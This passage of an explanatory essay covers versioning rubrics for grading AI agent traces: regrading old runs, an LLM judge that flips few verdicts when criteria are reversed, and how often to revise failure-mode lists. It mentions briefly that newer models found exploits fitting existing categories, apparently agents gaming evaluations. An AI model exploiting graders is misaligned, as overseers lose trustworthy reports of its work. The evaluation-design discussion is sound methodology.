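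Some old runs can't be regraded because their traces lack the evidence. Jarmak recommends a version number for the trace format as well. If an old trace contains no record of opened files, the agent may have opened none, the software may have failed to record them, or the older format may have kept them somewhere else. Marking the criterion as met would favour the old agent, and marking it as failed would favour the new one. It is more honest to leave the criterion blank and compare the agents on version 1 of the rubric.

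A judge may keep giving the same verdicts after a rubric is revised. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took medical conversations with answers from two models, reversed the meaning of the criterion and changed nothing else. The judge should have reversed its verdict every time, but it did so for only 16.8% of the answers from Gemma and 32.2% of those from Llama. A small language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some of them may have been faulty despite a manual check. Even so, a revised rubric should come with a few saved runs whose verdicts ought to change and a few whose verdicts ought to stay the same, so that the judge can be checked before everything is regraded.

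However much data was saved, regrading old runs only shows what the old agent did when nobody was checking for the new failure. Agents respond to their instructions, and developers respond to published criteria. If June's agent was told about the permission rule and January's wasn't, part of June's lead may come from the warning. Running January's agent again under the new conditions would settle this, if the provider still offers it.

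### How often to change the list

A list that changes with every new failure covers the most, but the meaning of its scores changes over time. When a search for better agents stops making progress, AdaMAST, built by Cemri and colleagues, rereads recent traces and adds, merges or relabels failure codes. This is sensible for feedback, which only has to fit the current agent, but a falling score could mean either a worse agent or a stricter list. Wang and colleagues had the same problem with labels that didn't come from a fixed list. When they grouped the labels into broader skills at different points in training, the number of skills ranged from 25 to 44, which made the points hard to compare.

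If a rubric's list of failure modes never changes, its scores can be compared over time, but they cover only the failures that mattered when the list was written. Developers who train on the list will also gradually improve their scores in ways that don't help users.

Keeping two levels avoids much of the conflict. The broad categories and their weights stay fixed for a set period, such as six months, while people add descriptions of new failures beneath them. "Incomplete" can then remain one line in the score, and a developer can still see which form of it the agent produced. The experience of Luo and colleagues suggests that the broad categories can last. Most of the new exploits that newer models found fitted the existing categories, and the researchers added a few more categories without changing the rules for judging a run.

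How long to keep a version of the rubric unchanged depends on what the scores are for. A public leaderboard needs long periods without changes because outsiders will compare results from different months. A company that uses the rubric to decide whether an agent may access customer accounts should update it more often to cover new failures, even though its scores will then be comparable over shorter periods. In both cases, the team should start checking for a severe new failure immediately. It can publish the result as a separate pass or fail, which keeps the existing score comparable until the team adds the criterion to the rubric.
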